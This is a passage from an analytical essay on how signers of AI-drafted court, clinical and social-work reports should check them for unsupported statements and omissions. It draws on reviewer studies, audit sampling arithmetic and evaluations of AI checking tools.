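Researchers often assume that people are worse at noticing omissions than errors. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) gives this as one reason to score AI notes mainly on completeness. The doctors in Biro's study were about equally poor at noticing both, so a rule that requires only "review" may be a weak check even against errors that are visible on the page.

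Having the source to hand helps a reviewer, but not enough. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays, highlighting important content that the summaries had left out. Without software help, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review. The sources averaged only 52 sentences for consultations and 115 for hospital stays, whereas a family's case file can run to hundreds of pages. An AI model drew up the list of true omissions, so the clinicians may have seen some of the "missed" facts and reasonably thought them unimportant.

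Human review works well on some errors. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and other healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks odd in its sentence, which prompts the reader to check it.

Nobody appears to have run a planted-error test on lawyers or social workers who check case documents. The closest evidence comes from interviews and surveys. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One gave the example of asking a research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity and getting a plausible answer that cites a case that does not support it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026)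 surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The students described their own habits, and careful students may notice more fabrications, but the finding fits the idea that people check for kinds of error they have already met. If so, they may be less likely to check for omissions, because few people have learned that a draft they signed left something out.

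*Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. This result does not show what caseworkers would do with an accurate answer that omitted a decisive fact.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two errors this causes, following incorrect advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag. The social worker who reads the example report could make both errors, by leaving "7 appointments" in place and by assuming that anything the draft doesn't mention was unimportant.

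The effort of correcting an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when a correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable views of AI. A signer can delete an invented study in a few seconds, but restoring a missing fact means opening the notes, finding the passage and writing a new sentence. The errors that most need correcting therefore also take the most effort to correct.

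Experts with a real stake in the result may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on work that resembled their own. This is a good reason to doubt that lawyers and social workers would trust AI as readily as the online workers did. But Biro's doctors were also experts, and they missed most of the planted errors.

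Reading the draft more carefully would not solve the problem of omissions. Suppose two fathers each miss two of six contact sessions, one because the centre was closed and the other because he forgot. An AI tool could write "The father missed two of six contact sessions" about both, and a signer who has only that sentence cannot tell which father it describes. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's AI rules by an author at a state appeals court, concludes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do.

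This is slightly too strong. A signer who was at the visit may remember the closed centre, and a reader who knows the legal test may notice that nobody has addressed part of it. The signer also doesn't have to rewrite the whole report, but she does have to go through the source again and decide what matters. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes a similar distinction about lists of acceptable answers that AI models write. A reviewer can strike out a wrong item because she can see it, but to recover a missing one she has to generate the list again.

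*Trusting the Tool* also summarises research in which people relied less on AI if they decided before seeing its recommendation. For a draft, this means listing the important facts from the source before reading what the AI wrote. AI checkers also found more omissions when they worked in that order. No study seems to have tested the order on people who check reports, so the case for requiring it rests on these related findings.

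### The four checks

A duty to verify should consist of checks that somebody could later confirm were done. In a support check, the signer finds the source passage for every factual statement and every authority and asks whether it supports the whole statement, since support is often partial. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a summary that valued a "life insurance policy" at $10 million when the witness had given the amount but had not mentioned life insurance. For a court decision, the signer should read enough to know that the court adopted the reasoning and did not attach an exception that defeats the point.

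Checking quotations is quicker but stricter. The signer compares each quotation with the original and corrects any word that differs. She should also check paraphrases of what someone said about fear, violence, pain or consent against the original, because softer words can change the decision. Where the exact words are available, quoting them is the simplest way to correct reframing.

The signer starts the coverage check from the source and applies the add-back test jointly to any material facts missing from the draft. The rule must also define the source. An AI summary of an interview should not count, because it may already omit a material fact. The signer should use the earliest record she can get, such as a recording, a transcript or notes made on the day.

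### Checking the example report

Suppose the social worker has 3,000 words of notes from her visits and reads 250 words a minute, and the draft contains the four statements with the planted errors. The times for the other steps are estimates.

| Step | Minutes | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the decision and what could change it: the child's safety, her wishes, and each parent's reliability | 2 | |
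| 2. With the draft closed, read the notes and list the material facts | 15 | Two missed sessions, the closed centre, "I'm scared when Dad shouts", 11 of 12 appointments |
| 3. Look for each listed fact in the draft | 4 | The closure is missing, "uneasy" is weaker than "scared", and 7 should be 11 |
| 4. Add the missing fact and the original words back, and ask whether the court could decide differently | 2 | It could, so both go in |
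| 5. Compare the words of everyone the draft quotes or paraphrases with the notes | 2 | She restores the child's sentence |
| 6. Find a source for every remaining statement | 5 | No source for the study, so she deletes it |

The whole check takes 30 minutes, half of it spent reading and listing. The coverage check finds three of the four errors. The support check is needed only for the invented study, the one error that most court rules address. If she did only step 6, she would remove the study and correct the attendance figure in five minutes, but the judge would not learn about the child's fear or the father's reason.

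The social worker could then sign a statement such as: "I compared this report with my notes of 3 and 17 March. Every factual statement has a basis in them. I have included every fact in them that I believe could change the decision about contact." This is more useful than a promise of careful review because it identifies the notes. A judge or the parents' lawyer can ask for them, and the list from step 2 would show how she did the check. If the centre's closure was in her notes of 10 March, the statement would also show that she hadn't checked those notes.

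### How far the duty should extend

Half an hour of checking is reasonable for a report that may determine when a child sees her father, but excessive for a letter asking to move a hearing. How much checking a signer must do should depend on three conditions.

How much a duty to verify requires should depend partly on whether an opponent has the source. Both sides of a lawsuit can read the published decisions, and the opponent has every reason to point out the ones a brief leaves out. An advocate should therefore have to check fully that her sources support what she writes, but make only a limited check for omissions. She may leave whole subjects to the other side, but she should not leave out a fact that changes what her own sentences convey. For example, a landlord's lawyer who states a rule about deposits has to include the exception that defeats it. She need not present the tenant's other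 arguments, and the candour rules already decide when she must cite an adverse ruling.

This line also settles the driver's case. His solicitor could leave out a quarrel he had at home that morning. But if the statement says he braked as soon as he saw the cyclist, it should also say that he had just looked up from his phone, because that changes what the sentence conveys. Some cases will be harder. If a claimant describes a knee injury without mentioning an earlier accident that hurt the same knee, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the accident is part of the same subject.

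The duty should also depend on whether the signer saw the events. A social worker who visited the family can add to her notes from memory if she checks them soon enough. A manager, the agency's lawyer and an official who works from an AI summary have no such memory, so they should either open the source or rely on a signed statement from someone who did. The solicitor should check a witness statement against the record of the interview, and the witness should check it against her memory. Asking her "What did you tell me that isn't in here?" will probably work better than asking whether everything in it is true.

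The third condition is what the person concerned can lose. If that is a child, a home, protection from deportation or the income they live on, someone other than the signer who has not seen the draft should also make the list in step 2. This takes about 15 minutes for the example report. If the report leaves out a fact on the second list, the signer has to explain why.

| Document | Does an opponent hold the source? | Did the signer see the events? | Support check | Coverage check |
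|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Yes, the published law | Not applicable | Full | Limited to what changes the meaning of its own statements |
| Pleading | Only some of it | The client may have, the lawyer did not | Full | Limited in the same way |
| Witness statement | Rarely | The witness did | Full | Full on the subjects it covers |
| Expert report | The records, but not the expert's interviews | Only the interviews | Full | Full |
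| Social-work assessment | Usually not in time | The social worker did | Full | Full |
| Agency's summary of an interview | The claimant remembers it but may not see the summary | Often not | Full | Full |
| Application without notice | The opponent is absent | Usually not | Full | Full, including what proper inquiries would reveal |
| Claimant's own form | There is no opponent | Yes | Facts she knows | Her own list, with no penalty for an honest gap |

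Experts, agencies and parties in one-sided hearings therefore owe both checks in full. An expert is not presenting a client's case, an agency often decides the case itself, and in a one-sided hearing the judge hears from only one party. A claimant who drafts her own appeal also has no opponent, but she would suffer from the gap herself, so penalising her for it would harm the person the duty should protect.

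### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at a rural American health system. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would need to write their own. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, which may still be quicker than writing a long note from scratch. Williams calls this problem in law the "verification-value paradox", because checking can use up most of what the tool saves.

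Whether AI drafting is worthwhile depends on the document. If the social worker would need 90 minutes to write the example report herself, a 30-minute check of the AI draft saves her about an hour. If she could write it in 35 minutes, she should do so. Williams lists writing the document oneself among a lawyer's options when checking takes a lot of work. The lawyer can also turn down the task, use the tool only for the parts she can check, or verify what she can and accept responsibility for the rest.

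People who write from notes have to read them, but an AI drafting tool lets them skip that reading. The coverage check mostly restores it. An agency that counts the skipped reading as time saved shifts work onto the people it reports on, who will spend much longer on an appeal than the social worker would have spent reading her notes.

### Human drafters also omit and slant

Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and in the first collection 56% of the discrepancies of all grades were missing facts. Some discrepancies changed the degree of certainty. One note, for example, recorded a definite injury where the doctor had said "i think you've got a little contusion". The consultations in the first collection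 used actors as patients, and an AI auditor applied a strict standard, so the averages probably overstate the number of discrepancies a busy doctor would call errors. Even so, the results give good reason to require coverage checks for documents written by people as well as by AI.

The duty should apply to every document of a given kind, no matter who or what drafted it. Florida's new clause on citations already works this way. A duty that applied only to AI drafts would give signers a reason to hide their use of AI, as nearly all filers in Canada's Federal Court may have done.

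AI strengthens the case for a duty to verify. A social worker who writes her own report has worked from the sources at least once, whereas one who signs an AI draft may never have done so. Bias in a single tool can also affect every family in a council's area, not just the cases one social worker handles.

### Could the signature become a formality?

Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents with invented content even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. He points out that a certificate indicates that a review took place but not whether it was effective.

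Longer certificates won't make checks more careful, because people who sign dozens of them will stop reading them. Requiring the certificate to name the source helps, because the signer cannot truthfully complete it without opening a source. Keeping a list of the facts checked helps more, because an empty or copied list is easy to recognise. Neither guarantees a good check, since someone in a hurry can still write a poor list.

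Honest signers will also disagree about which facts matter. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether an AI checker's warnings were genuine and agreed only slightly (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Courts and regulators should therefore punish a signer who did not make the comparison or who knowingly left out a decisive fact. A signer who made the comparison but misjudged a borderline fact should only have to correct the document. This would also give opponents less reason to file a motion for sanctions over every omission.

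### Review by the person described

The cheapest alternative is to show the draft to the people it describes. The parents in the example report could correct the attendance figure and explain the missed sessions.

The people a report describes are less likely to know what the court will consider important. An agency could ask them specific questions instead of asking whether the report is accurate. Asking the father "Is there a reason for anything we say you failed to do?" would probably lead him to mention the closed centre. The agency should also record his answer beside the report but not let him rewrite the report, because people have an interest in removing true statements that harm them.

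Review by the family can also be dangerous. If the council shows the father a draft that quotes his daughter as saying she is scared of him, he may be angry with her before the court has decided anything. A partner who has reported violence faces the same risk. In these cases the person best able to correct one part of the report should not see another part, so family review can supplement the signer's checks but can't replace them.

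### Random audits

Auditors check a random sample of finished documents against their sources. If a share *p* of documents contains a serious error, a sample of *n* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. If 5% of documents contain a serious error, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. Bedi and colleagues use the same formula to calculate that their system needs at least 19 example documents when the tolerated risk is 15%.

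| Share of documents with a serious error | Documents needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 15% | 19 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

This assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If she spots only half of them, as the clinicians roughly did, 59 documents give her a 78% chance of finding at least one error, and she needs 119 to reach 95%. Auditors who read only the finished reports would need far more, and would miss some omissions however many they read.

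The accuracy of an estimated failure rate depends much more on the sample's size than on its share of the total. The Home Office's specialists may have checked only about 0.4% of the AI summaries of asylum interviews, but if they chose their 203 at random, the 22% failure rate is accurate to within about six percentage points. The weakness is that nobody corrected the summaries outside the sample.

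Suppose an agency signs 1,000 reports a month and 50 contain a serious error. An audit of 59 reports would be expected to include about three of the 50. At half an hour per report, the audit would take 29.5 hours, compared with 500 hours to check every report. The families in the other 47 or so faulty reports would gain nothing directly, but the agency would learn that it had a problem and which tool or team it came from. If auditors told each social worker what they found, she would also have the experience that seems to make people check more.

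Of these methods, only audits could reveal a bias like the one Rickman found in summaries of men's and women's care needs. To find such a bias, the agency has to sample each group separately, since 59 reports drawn from everyone may include only a few about people with a particular disability or first language. Agencies with many similar documents should therefore run audits in addition to the signer's checks. A lawyer who files three witness statements a month has too few for an audit to be informative.

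### A second AI model as checker

AI checkers are cheap, don't get tired, and are already useful for checking citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55.0%, which implies that about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer can clear a false warning about a citation in a few minutes, so this many false warnings is acceptable, but all the models struggled with subtle errors. Liu and colleagues also warn that litigants without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and should do better.

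Omissions are harder to check for. The earlier tests by Fox and colleagues used notes from which someone had deliberately removed one fact. When they ran their checkers on 261 real notes from three commercial tools, the version that checks facts one by one flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission (52%). It also flagged 22% of the 174 notes in which earlier reviewers had found nothing wrong, although some may contain omissions nobody had noticed. In about three-quarters of the 45 cases, a warning identified the missing fact that the reviewers had verified, so the warnings are worth reading. But an agency that treated the absence of a warning as clearance would have passed 42 notes with known omissions.

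Another checker, a single long prompt, wrongly flagged between 30% and 71% of the apparently sound notes, depending on which product wrote them. An agency therefore has to test a checker on its own documents before relying on it. It should also read the checker's instructions, because Fox and colleagues' own company had been instructing its checker that omissions "are NOT errors".

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, train a model to identify important facts, using 5,000 hospital admissions and the summaries clinicians wrote of them. For a new patient, the model ranks the sentences in the record, and a second model checks whether the AI summary includes the top 100. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest warnings for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed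 an average of 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a system that asked an AI model to judge importance directly.

A similar checker for court reports could learn from an agency's old assessments, but it would also reproduce their omissions. If social workers rarely recorded why a parent missed contact, the model would rank a contact centre's closure as unimportant. Agencies would need to train it on reports that someone had already checked for completeness.

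Bedi and colleagues' system marks source sentences that a summary has probably left out. It raised the share of omissions that came to clinicians' attention from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no extra time. Most of that gain came from the software's marks, as the share the clinicians found themselves rose only to 60.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). The system was less helpful on long documents. To keep the expected share of unmarked omissions below 15%, it had to mark between 62% and 72% of the source sentences in three of the five collections, which would save a reviewer little reading.

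Farzi and colleagues' prototype is the closest to a coverage check for lawyers. It extracts facts from a deposition (testimony given under oath before trial) and lists which ones a summary covers fully, partly or not at all. Each fact has a page and line number so that a lawyer can find the testimony. They demonstrated the prototype on nine transcripts of about 3,760 lines each but did not measure whether lawyers using it found more omissions.

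Having a second model redo the first one's work is a stronger check than asking it to inspect that work. *VADE* (2026) reports a test on AI-written reference analyses in which independent reproduction had already found defects. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the same evidence and asked to inspect the analyses instead, it found 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. It mostly caught missing evidence and wrong numbers, but missed 16 of 28 cases in which the analysis was consistent and the evidence also supported a different reasonable answer. The example report is consistent in the same way, since its account of a father who skips sessions and a mildly uneasy child is believable.

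AI checkers should therefore suggest facts for the signer to consider but should never certify that a document is complete. The best time to use one is after step 2, once the social worker has written her own list. The software may then add facts she overlooked, and she has less reason to assume its list is complete.
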